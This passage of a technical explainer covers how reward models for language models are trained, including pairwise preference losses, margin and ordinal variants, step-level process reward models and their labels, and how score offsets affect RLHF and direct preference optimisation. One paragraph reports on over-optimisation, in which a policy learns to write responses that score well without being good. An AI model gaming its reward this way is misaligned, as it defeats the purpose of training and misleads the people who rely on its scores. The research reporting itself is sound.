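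Losing the offset helps during training because the reward model doesn't have to learn which prompts are difficult. But it leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, so before reinforcement learning began, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores to make the labellers' example answers average zero. Only what the two responses have in common cancels. Length, formatting and tone differ within a pair, so a reward model can still learn to favour long answers.

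Comparisons between responses to different prompts would determine the offsets. Sun and colleagues recommend collecting them, arguing that such responses differ more in quality and that raters make fewer mistakes when the gap is large. In their simplified model, making the variance in quality ten times larger raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 84.3%. But much of the extra gap may come from the prompts, and raters would then mostly be reporting which question was easier to answer well. The argument also depends on people being able to judge responses as different as a limerick and tax advice on one scale.

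### Rankings

The Gumbel assumption extends to more than two responses. Add a third explanation, C, which claims that the sky reflects the sea, and give it a score of 0. If a rater perceives all three with independent Gumbel errors, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is

e^(r_A)/(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)) × e^(r_B)/(e^(r_B) + e^(r_C))

The first factor is the probability that A is the best of the three, and the second is the probability that B beats C. With scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0, their product is 0.736 × 0.622 = 0.458, and the loss is 0.78. Statisticians call this the Plackett–Luce model, and with two responses it reduces to Bradley–Terry. Lambert mentions that Starling, an early open chat model, used a reward model trained this way.

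Splitting a ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, produces pairs that aren't independent. Once a labeller has put A above B and B above C, the pair that puts A above C adds no information. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs and could influence eight separate updates.

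"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" avoided overfitting by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update. The reward model then predicted unseen comparisons much better. Training also took less compute, since the network had to process each response only once.

### Strength of preference

To make use of the strength of a preference, which the plain loss ignores, Meta's researchers subtracted a number m from the margin in *Llama 2* (2023):

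−log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

In the variant with the larger margins, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or "unsure". If a rater calls the child-friendly explanation significantly better, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a loss of −log σ(2.0 − 0.5 − 3) = −log σ(−1.5) = 1.701. This is the same loss that swapped scores would give without a margin, and training keeps pushing the scores apart strongly until their difference is well above 3.

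The extra term made the Llama 2 reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear winner, but it also pushed the scores towards two extremes. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because its benefits diminished as training scaled up.

Xie and colleagues' baselines don't strongly support it either. Adding a margin term lowered both models' average RewardBench accuracy, and weighting the loss by strength of preference, as Wang and colleagues did for NVIDIA, made little difference. Xie and colleagues suspect that noisy strength labels caused this, which would also explain why NVIDIA's carefully filtered labels worked better.

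Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that these methods don't follow from any model of how raters choose between "better" and "slightly better", so developers have to guess the numbers. They use ordinal regression instead, which divides the range of possible margins into intervals, one for each label, and learns the boundaries from the data. The probability of a label is

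σ(upper boundary − margin) − σ(lower boundary − margin)

If training had put the boundaries of "slightly better" at 0.5 and 2, a margin of 1.5 would give that label a probability of 0.35. On new data, the models predicted the strength of preference to within one level about 85% of the time. Their reported accuracy on chat, reasoning and safety tasks was equal to or better than that of the older methods.

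### Can one comparison per response be enough?

The Bradley–Terry model works best when each item takes part in many comparisons. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous language models. It ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a reward model's training data, each response usually appears in only one pair, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

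If every response had its own freely adjustable score, training would push each winner's score toward plus infinity and each loser's toward minus infinity. The reward model avoids this because it computes scores from the text, so what it learns from one pair about clear wording for children carries over to other explanations.

Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a smooth function of the text's representation, a suitable network trained on enough pairs will recover the true differences in reward. The theorem assumes that the representation is fixed and that training comes close to the best possible fit. RLHF developers usually train the entire language model, so the representation changes, and they have no way to check how close the fit is to the best possible one.

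The proof also shows that the method is weakest when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1, where a small error in the probability produces a larger error in the margin. At 99%, the margin error is about 25 times as large as the same small probability error would produce at 50%. Pairs of similar quality are therefore best for measuring differences in reward.

### What if everyone agrees?

If every rater prefers A, the correct probability is 1, which no finite margin can produce. A margin of 4.6 still leaves a loss of 0.01, and the gradient never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margin. Sun and colleagues cite Azar and colleagues (2023), who found that this can cause severe overfitting in direct preference optimisation.

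When each pair has only one label, every pair looks unanimous, so the data don't distinguish a preference that everyone shares from one that 60% of people hold. Once a reward model ranks all its training pairs correctly, it can lower the loss further just by doubling every score. Afsharrad and colleagues prove a version of this for their own losses and add a penalty to prevent it. Most developers use a simpler safeguard, which is to go through the data only once.

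Growing scores may do harm later. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss are prone to over-optimisation, in which a policy learns to write responses that score well without being good. They traced this mainly to internal representations whose sizes vary too much between responses, and their remedy penalises extreme scores. When Xie and colleagues tried the remedy, average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed (72.2% with it, 72.3% without), but that benchmark doesn't test for over-optimisation.

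Another option is label smoothing, which replaces "A won" with something like "A won with probability 0.95". The loss is then lowest at a finite margin, about 2.9. But smoothing also weakens the updates for pairs the model still gets wrong, and in Xie and colleagues' experiments it lowered average accuracy for both models.

### What if preferences go in circles?

Giving each response a single score implies a single order, so if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. The Bradley–Terry model also determines what share of people will prefer A to C. If 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the log odds add up, and the model predicts that 94% will prefer A to C. If the true figure is 85%, the model is wrong even though nobody's preferences are circular.

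*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that one set of scores can fit the data perfectly if and only if the log odds of the preferences sum to zero around every closed loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A.

Pooled preferences can form a circle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three explanations A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The log odds are 0.69 for each pair and sum to 2.08, but in a Bradley–Terry model they must sum to zero. The best-fitting model gives all three explanations the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, when the actual share is two-thirds.

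Passing the test doesn't prove that the scores measure quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* also shows that a habitual preference for short answers or familiar formats can fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, because a score can include a bonus for being short. The test therefore can't detect some of the worst errors in preference data.

### What if raters want different things?

Suppose half the raters are parents, who nearly always prefer the child-friendly explanation, and half are physics teachers, who nearly always prefer the technical one. The overall split is 50–50, so the two explanations get equal scores. They would also get equal scores if they were so similar that every rater was guessing. The model treats disagreement as random variation around a single score shared by all raters, so it can't represent two groups with firm and opposite views.

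How much this matters depends on the raters. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6%, so they generalized well to new labellers. But all the labellers were contractors on the same project following the same instructions, and the public is surely more varied.

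*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each possible rating of a response. The probability that A beats B is then the probability that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which each response's ratings follow a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. When people disagree about a response, its distribution can have one peak at a high rating and another at a low one.

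This solves only part of the problem, because the method draws the two ratings independently. The same parent rates the simple explanation highly and the technical one poorly, and independent draws lose that connection. The reported results are good, with a 32-billion-parameter model averaging 74.2 over four benchmarks against 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model. But the two are built on different language models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the new objective.

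Raters sometimes have no preference, but the plain model doesn't allow for ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on generating video, notes that the standard loss often leaves large margins between responses that people consider equal. It adds "tie" as a third outcome with its own probability, which keeps those margins near zero. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) instead replaces the sigmoid with a non-decreasing curve fitted to the data, so a flat stretch at 50% can represent pairs that can't be ranked from the data.

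### Does a reward model need accurate probabilities?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to score A above B whenever A is better, and doesn't have to predict how many people prefer A. Best-of-N sampling, for example, would pick the same response if every score were doubled, cubed or put through any other function that preserves their order. If they are right, many of these worries are unimportant.

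On this view, the Gumbel distribution isn't needed. The argument requires only that raters choose the better response at least half the time, and do so more reliably as the gap in quality grows. Both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models meet these conditions. Other training methods are then legitimate too. Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier trained on one response at a time, labeled 1 if it won its comparison and 0 if it lost, and they tested it extensively against the pairwise loss.

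The reply answers the objection about the shape of the noise, but it doesn't apply to circular preferences, which have no order to preserve. The formal guarantee is also narrower than the argument, since it covers only a model that agrees with more than 85% of the raters' labels. InstructGPT's reward models agreed with about 72%, roughly the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. A policy free to give the single best response to every prompt would need only the order. But the penalty for drifting from its starting point keeps the policy producing a mixture of responses, so its average score matters. Suppose one policy's responses always score 1, while another's score 0 half the time and 3 the other half. The second has the higher average, 1.5. If we lower the top score from 3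 to 1.5, the order of the responses stays the same, but the second policy's average falls to 0.75, below the first's.

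## How is a model trained on the correctness of each step?

Unlike a preference label, which compares two responses, a step label applies to one line of one solution. Developers use step labels to train a language model as a classifier that predicts, at the end of each step, whether that step is correct.

### From a solution to a loss

Suppose a language model writes this solution to the pens problem:

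1. 12/3 = 4, so there are four lots of three pens.
2. 4 × 2 = 6.
3. So the pens cost $6.

Training requires a way to identify where each step ends. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their solution-generating model to start a new line for every step, so a line break marks the end of each step. The reward model processes the problem and the whole solution in one pass. Because it works from left to right, its internal state at the end of line 2 depends on the problem and the first two lines, but not on line 3. The output layer turns that state into a score z, and p = σ(z) is the predicted probability that line 2 is correct.

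The network produces an output at every token, but only the last token of each step has a label for whether the step is correct. Lambert's example code masks every other token by assigning it the value −100, which excludes it from the loss. The masked tokens still affect the predictions, since the network has processed them by the time it reaches the end of the step.

Each labelled step adds its own cross-entropy to the loss. To see what a label does to a score, differentiate −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] with respect to z. The sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), and everything simplifies to

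p − y

If the network gives line 1 a probability of 0.95 and line 2 a probability of 0.80, training pushes the first score up with a gradient of size 0.05 and the second down with a gradient of size 0.80. Unlike in the pairwise loss, each line's gradient depends only on its own prediction and label.

Some process reward models have several outputs per step. With two outputs, a for "correct" and b for "incorrect", the probability that the step is correct is e^a/(e^a + e^b), which equals σ(a − b). This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, but both outputs are for the same step, so the loss is still pointwise.

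### Which output makes the loss smallest?

Take all the steps that the network can't tell apart, given their prefixes, and suppose that a share q of them have the label "correct". If the network outputs p for all of them, the average loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The derivative of the average loss with respect to the model's output p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. The best output is therefore q, the probability that a step is correct given its prefix. For example, if 90% of the steps are correct, the average loss is 0.44 at p = 0.7, 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 0.47 at p = 0.99.

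The line 4 × 2 = 6 is wrong, so a perfect network would output a probability of 0 for it. A real network outputs probabilities between 0 and 1 because it can't always determine from the text whether a step is correct, and because the people who wrote the labels may have made mistakes or disagreed.

The correctness labels also determine the zero point of the scores, which preference pairs leave undetermined. Adding 100 to every score in the pens solution would not change the differences between lines, but it would raise the loss on the incorrect line from 1.61 to about 101.

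### Why classification suits steps

The network can learn from a single solution because each step has its own label. The correct pens solution, for example, has two steps, both labeled 1. A pairwise loss would provide no training signal from that solution alone, because neither step is worse than the other.

Line 1 of the faulty solution is better than line 2, but training the network to score it higher would mean comparing lines with different prefixes. Line 1 begins the problem, and line 2 continues after 12/3 = 4. Subtracting their scores therefore wouldn't cancel the effect of the prefix, whereas subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt cancels the effect of the prompt.

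A network could also learn to rank such pairs without checking any arithmetic. If labelling stops at the first error, as it usually does, the incorrect line is always the last one labelled, so giving earlier lines higher scores would rank every pair correctly.

To compare steps fairly, someone has to produce two candidates that follow the same prefix. Lightman and colleagues first had people label several alternatives at each step, but the alternatives were often repetitive, and the labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. After about 40,000 labels, roughly 5% of the final dataset, the team switched to labelling complete solutions written in advance. Researchers have since trained models on pairs of candidate steps, but training a model to classify each step as correct or incorrect doesn't require pairs.

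### What human labellers mark

Uesato and colleagues, who introduced the terms for outcome- and process-supervised reward models, collected a small set of step labels. They showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step was a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or had to be undone to reach the right answer. That mark determined the label of every step in the solution, with steps before it labeled correct and the marked step and all later ones labeled incorrect. The final dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

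PRM800K, the dataset Lightman and colleagues published six months later, has about 80 times as many labels. A model based on GPT-4 generated the solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. Labellers knew the correct final answer but didn't see a reference solution. Seeing one might have biased them towards one method. To qualify for the main phase of labelling, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions.

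The instructions defined three classes of step. A neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is negative. In the pens problem, "12/3 = 4" would be positive, "there are 12 pens" neutral and "4 × 2 = 6" negative. The main text of the paper describes the neutral class differently, as covering ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading step or a technically valid but poor suggestion.

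Under either definition, the labels measure more than correctness, since a step can be labeled negative for being unreasonable even if it contains no false statement. Whether neutral steps counted as positive or negative made little difference to the results. When the researchers used the model to choose among solutions, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems if they counted neutral steps as positive and 77.4% if negative.

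When choosing which solutions to label, the researchers favored those with a wrong final answer but a high score from their latest process reward model, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation with smaller models, this strategy needed about 2.6 times less data than random selection. It also skewed the dataset, PRM800K, toward wrong answers. Only 14.2% of its solutions reach the correct answer, although 73.1% of the steps are correct.

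### Why labelling stops at the first error

Line 3 of the faulty pens solution follows logically from line 2 but is false. Uesato and colleagues would count it as incorrect, but Lightman and colleagues give it no label, so the line doesn't affect training.

Stopping at the first mistake saves labour and made the comparison with outcome labels cleaner. Both kinds of label show whether a solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first one.

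Training on labels up to the first error is equivalent to training the network to predict where that error is. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* writes the objective in this form. Take the first two lines of the faulty solution, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80 of being correct. The network's predictions for the first error are then:

- line 1: 0.05
- line 2: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19
- no error: 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

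These add up to 1. The first error is in line 2, to which the network assigns a probability of 0.19, and −log 0.19 is 1.66, which equals the sum of the two lines' cross-entropies. Minimising the step losses therefore maximises the probability that the network assigns to the true location.

### Step labels against final answers and majority votes

Lightman and colleagues tested their models by having them choose among many solutions to the same problem. With 1,860 solutions to choose from, the process model reached its 78.2% on 500 held-out MATH problems, well ahead of an outcome model and of majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. The researchers also used recent exam questions, with 100 solutions for each:

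| Exam | Questions | Process model | Outcome model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

Each row is based on few questions, but the process model scored highest in every row. The outcome model scored lower than a simple vote on all three AP exams.

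These scores date from 2023 and are mainly useful for comparing types of labels. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the two reward models trained on different solutions. The smaller runs on identical solutions are better evidence, and they included a third model that helps explain the result. Like an outcome model, it trained on one label per solution, but the label came from the large process model instead of the final answer. A solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning could therefore count as incorrect. This model beat the one trained on final answers, but the model trained on step labels was still clearly better. This suggests that step labels help both by catching bad reasoning behind right answers and by showing where the error is.

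Uesato and colleagues had found almost no difference between their outcome and process models on the easier problems of GSM8K. The outcome model's predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on, which suggests an explanation. Bad reasoning seldom produces the right answer on grade-school problems, so a network may do well on final-answer labels by learning to spot bad reasoning. The process model also started from the outcome model's parameters, which made a similar result more likely.

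### Labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a language model and an answer key. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a language model called the completer writes several continuations from the end of the step (eight in the main experiments), and a program checks their final answers. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

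The results for the pens problem might look like this:

| Solution so far | Continuations that reach $8 | Soft label | Hard label | Is the last line correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12/3 = 4 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | yes |
| 12/3 = 4, then 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 12/3 = 4, then 4 × 2 = 6 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | no |

In the last row, the completer noticed the mistake twice and corrected it, so a false line got the hard label "correct".

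The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, but with soft labels, the output that minimizes it is the probability that this particular completer will reach the right answer from this point. The labels therefore depend on the completer as well as the step. A stronger completer recovers from more mistakes, which raises the labels of incorrect steps. Correct steps get lower labels when the completer is weaker, because it often fails to finish the solution.

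Hard labels depend on the number of continuations too. If each one succeeds with probability r, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)^N

Suppose the completer recovers from a mistake one time in ten. With four continuations, the incorrect step gets the label "correct" 34% of the time, and with eight, 57%. Suppose instead that a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the completer solves it only one time in twenty. With eight continuations, the step gets the label "incorrect" 66% of the time. Sampling more continuations makes this second error less likely but the first more likely.

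*Math-Shepherd* reports a similar pattern from comparing its labels with 160 GSM8K steps marked by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at four continuations and became less accurate with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as continuations were added, but training on them didn't produce a noticeably better model.

*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses soft labels and gives another reason for them. It argues that uncertain labels, those near 0.5, produce weaker gradients and so influence training less. This is true only if the prediction is also near 0.5. The push is p − y, so a prediction of 0.95 with a label of 0.5 still gets a push of 0.45.

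Sampling eight continuations for every step takes a lot of computing. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method that needs less, which an earlier system called OmegaPRM introduced. Since only the first error matters, the method can look for it by binary search. In an incorrect solution with 16 steps, it samples continuations from step 8. If some succeed, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. It finds the step in four rounds, compared with up to 16 if every step is checked. If the completer repairs a mistake, the search can still go to the wrong half.

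The sampled labels worked well for choosing among solutions. *Math-Shepherd* reports that a model trained on them beat one trained on PRM800K on the MATH benchmark. The paper attributes this to having four times as much data, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from a GPT-4 model and differing from those its own models wrote.

### Which labels teach a model to find errors?

A reward model can choose a solution with the right answer and still miss the errors in it. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests error-finding directly. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by 12 open language models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, a model must identify the first incorrect step or report that there is none.

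The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them. A model that finds 12.1% of the errors and correctly reports "no error" for 54.4% of the correct solutions scores 19.8, much closer to the lower accuracy. A model that always reports "no error" scores zero. The test also requires an absolute judgement. A process reward model can make one by flagging the first step whose probability of being correct falls below 0.5, whereas scores with an arbitrary zero point have no natural cut-off.

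Even experts found the marking difficult. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training, kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed on the first error, and so discarded about 30% of solutions. They also found that a correct final answer is weaker evidence of correct reasoning on harder problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing an error was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

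Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used the benchmark to compare sources of step labels. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on each:

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
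| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, new data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions. In one, the labels came from sampled continuations, and in the other, a 72-billion-parameter language model read each solution and marked its steps. The language model's labels gave a higher average. Human labels did best with the least data, even though they covered only MATH problems. But they were for different solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

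Sampled labels did better than the other sources on GSM8K but much worse on the two hardest sets. This is what we would expect if eventual success is a good sign that a step is correct on easy problems but not on hard ones. The failure is clearest for solutions that contain an error but end in the right answer. Among 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH, the model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in 1.2%, while the model trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%.

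The order reversed when the models had to choose the best of eight solutions and only the final answer counted. Models trained on the new sampled labels averaged 65.9% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for the human labels. The differences are small, and majority voting did better than all three, at 66.2%. The order still makes sense, because the chance of reaching a correct final answer is the right thing to estimate when the steps aren't checked.

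Zhang and colleagues also looked for better ways to use sampled labels. They got the best results by labelling a step incorrect only when all eight continuations failed. Stricter thresholds for counting a step as correct did worse, which suggests that penalising correct but difficult steps does more harm than accepting some mistakes that later steps repair.

Combining sampled labels with the judge's gave a bigger improvement. The researchers kept a solution only if both methods put the first error in the same place. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and a model trained on them did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Hard labels were also clearly better than soft ones on the filtered data, although there had been little difference before filtering. The researchers think this is because a correct step should have a target of 1, so a soft label of 0.6 blurs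 the line between correct and incorrect steps.

Trained on 1.5 million filtered solutions, their 7-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 73.5, and a 72-billion-parameter version reached 78.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that they only prompted to criticise the solutions, scored 87.9.

### Newer sources of step labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trains a process reward model without human step labels or an answer key. The method inserts a plus sign after each step before a supposed error and a minus sign after the error, then measures the probability a general language model assigns to those signs. If the model assigns 0.9 to the plus after "12/3 = 4" and 0.7 to the minus after "4 × 2 = 6", the guess that line 2 contains the first error scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Several solutions go into the same context, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later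 ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the process reward model to choose error locations with high joint scores.

The resulting model has an average F1 of about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with about 37 when the same language model judges each solution separately. Zhang and colleagues got 46.5 with a judge's labels and 56.5 with human labels, though the underlying models differ in size and training. In a best-of-eight test, the resulting model averaged 60.1%, and the same network trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 60.0%. But the ten process reward models in that test ranged only from 60.0% to 60.8%, so the test could hardly have shown a difference.

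Some newer verifiers write an explanation before they judge a step. *VeriGate* (2026) calls these generative process reward models, and calls those that output only a score discriminative. Developers can train a generative verifier to predict the next token of a written critique, so they no longer need a classification loss on a single output. The verdict is still absolute, because the verifier judges a step without comparing it to an alternative.

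Labels can also come from software. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites recent work that trains step verifiers with formal verification tools, which are programs that check reasoning mechanically. AI agents carry out tasks through a series of actions, and there is often no clear standard for whether a single action is correct. Developers then estimate the action's quality from the eventual outcome, as they do with sampled continuations in mathematics.

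Human and carefully filtered labels still seem to matter for finding errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) compared a new training method with several others on ProcessBench. The new method beat an ordinary supervised model in the same set-up by 9.2%, and on MATH it also beat the model that Zhang and colleagues released at the start of 2025. But their model had the best overall result, which the paper attributes to that model's additional large-scale step supervision.

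## What do the resulting scores mean, and what can they be used for?

Suppose two networks each score two versions of the second line of the pens solution. The first network gives the correct version, 4 × 2 = 8, a raw score of 5 and the incorrect version, 4 × 2 = 6, a raw score of 4. The second gives them 0.5 and −0.5. Both networks score the correct version 1 point higher, so their contrastive losses are equal. But the first network's pointwise loss is more than four times as high, because a score of 4 corresponds to a 98% probability that 4 × 2 = 6 is correct.

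| Correct line, incorrect line | Margin | Average | Contrastive loss | Pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.313 | 0.007 + 4.018 = 4.025 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.474 + 0.474 = 0.948 |

The two networks differ only in the average of their scores. Write a for the average and m for the margin, so that the correct line scores a + m/2 and the incorrect line a − m/2. The contrastive loss is then

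log(1 + e^−m)

The pointwise loss is log(1 + e^−(a + m/2)) + log(1 + e^(a − m/2)), and multiplying out the brackets gives

log(1 + e^−m + e^(−m/2) · (e^a + e^−a))

Only the pointwise loss depends on the average score a. For any margin, this loss is lowest at a = 0, where e^a + e^−a is smallest. Its slope with respect to a is the sum of the two predicted probabilities minus 1. For the first network, the slope is 0.993 + 0.982 − 1 = 0.975, so training pushes the average down strongly. For the second, it is 0.622 + 0.378 − 1 = 0, so training widens the margin without changing the average.

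Agrawal and colleagues apply the same algebra to scores that are already probabilities, for which the best average is one half. They call the average a nuisance quantity because only the margin matters when a policy chooses between two steps after the same prefix. The average matters a great deal for other uses of the scores.

### What does a single score mean?

A raw score of 4 from a pointwise model is a prediction that the line is correct with probability σ(4), or about 98%. The prediction may be wrong, but we can check it by collecting many lines with that score and counting how many are correct.

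A score of 4 from a contrastive model is not such a prediction, because the score is relative. Lambert describes the output as the relative likelihood that someone chooses the text. Applying the sigmoid to a single score gives the probability that the response is preferred to another response to the same prompt that scores 0. This probability is uninformative unless the developers have arranged for a particular response to score 0.

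*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt x. This offset cancels in the contrastive loss.

A real network's offsets aren't random, because the same weights score every response. If the network has learned to reward clear wording, clear answers will probably get higher scores on most prompts. But training never tests the level of the scores, so we can't tell how much of the score gap between answers to two different prompts reflects a difference in quality.

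### Where the offset does no harm

Best-of-N sampling on one prompt is safe, because adding the same offset to every score preserves their order.

Reinforcement learning is also safe in principle. For each prompt, the usual aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalizes drift from the starting policy, π_ref. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) to every score raises the first term by exactly c(x) for every policy, because the probabilities of a policy's responses sum to 1. The addition therefore doesn't change which policy is best.

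The formula for the best policy shows the same thing. Multiply each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), and let Z(x) be the sum of the results over all possible responses. Dividing by Z(x) gives a probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

With this definition, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the optimum. Adding an offset c(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator of π* and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels.

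For example, suppose the starting policy writes each of the two explanations of the sky half the time, and β is 1. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the best policy writes the child-friendly one 81.8% of the time. Raising the scores to 102.0 and 100.5 doesn't change that percentage.

Although the offset doesn't change the optimum, it can make the optimum harder to reach. A basic policy-gradient algorithm samples responses and raises the probability of each in proportion to its score. With scores of 102.0 and 100.5, both responses get a large push upwards, and the effect of the 1.5 difference becomes clear only after averaging over many samples. *Direct Preference Optimization* warns that the resulting variance could make learning unstable. The standard solution is to remove the offset by subtracting a baseline, such as the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. In this example,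 that leaves scores of 1.5 and −1.5.

### How direct preference optimisation uses the free offset

Direct preference optimisation can do without a separate reward model because the offset is free. Solving the formula for the best policy for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is far too many. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

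−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

which contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. With a pointwise loss on single responses, β log Z(x) would remain, and the developers would have to estimate it.

The method does end up with a particular offset, because the policy's implied score for a response, β log(π/π_ref), is zero when the trained policy is as likely to write it as the starting policy was. A positive score means that training has made the response more likely, which could happen even to a terrible answer if the one it was paired with was worse. In the sky example, the implied scores are 0.49 and −1.01, which are again 1.5 apart.

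### Where the offset does harm

Suppose a company reads last week's lowest-scoring answers to find the topics its assistant handles badly. If a limerick scored 3.2 and some tax advice scored 1.1, the advice may be worse, or tax questions may have a lower offset. The same problem arises when developers pool answers to thousands of prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones as training examples.

An acceptance threshold has the same weakness. If a system accepts any line with a score above 0, it accepts 4 × 2 = 6 when it uses the network with scores of 5 and 4, but rejects it when it uses the one with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. Agrawal and colleagues write the average of the correct and incorrect lines' scores as a and the margin between them as m, so the incorrect line passes a threshold τ whenever m ≤ 2(a − τ). With an average of 4.5 and a threshold of 0, the margin would have to exceed 9 to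 reject the incorrect line. They note that widening the margin reduces false positives only if the average doesn't also rise.

A contrastive model also can't learn from a comparison whether both responses are bad. Suppose one explanation of why the sky is blue says that it reflects the sea, and another says that someone painted it. Most raters would choose the first, and training would raise its score just as if they had preferred it to a good explanation. If best-of-N sampling produces only bad explanations, the user gets the least bad one, and its score doesn't reliably show that it is bad. Under a pointwise loss, both explanations would have the label "incorrect", and training would lower both scores.

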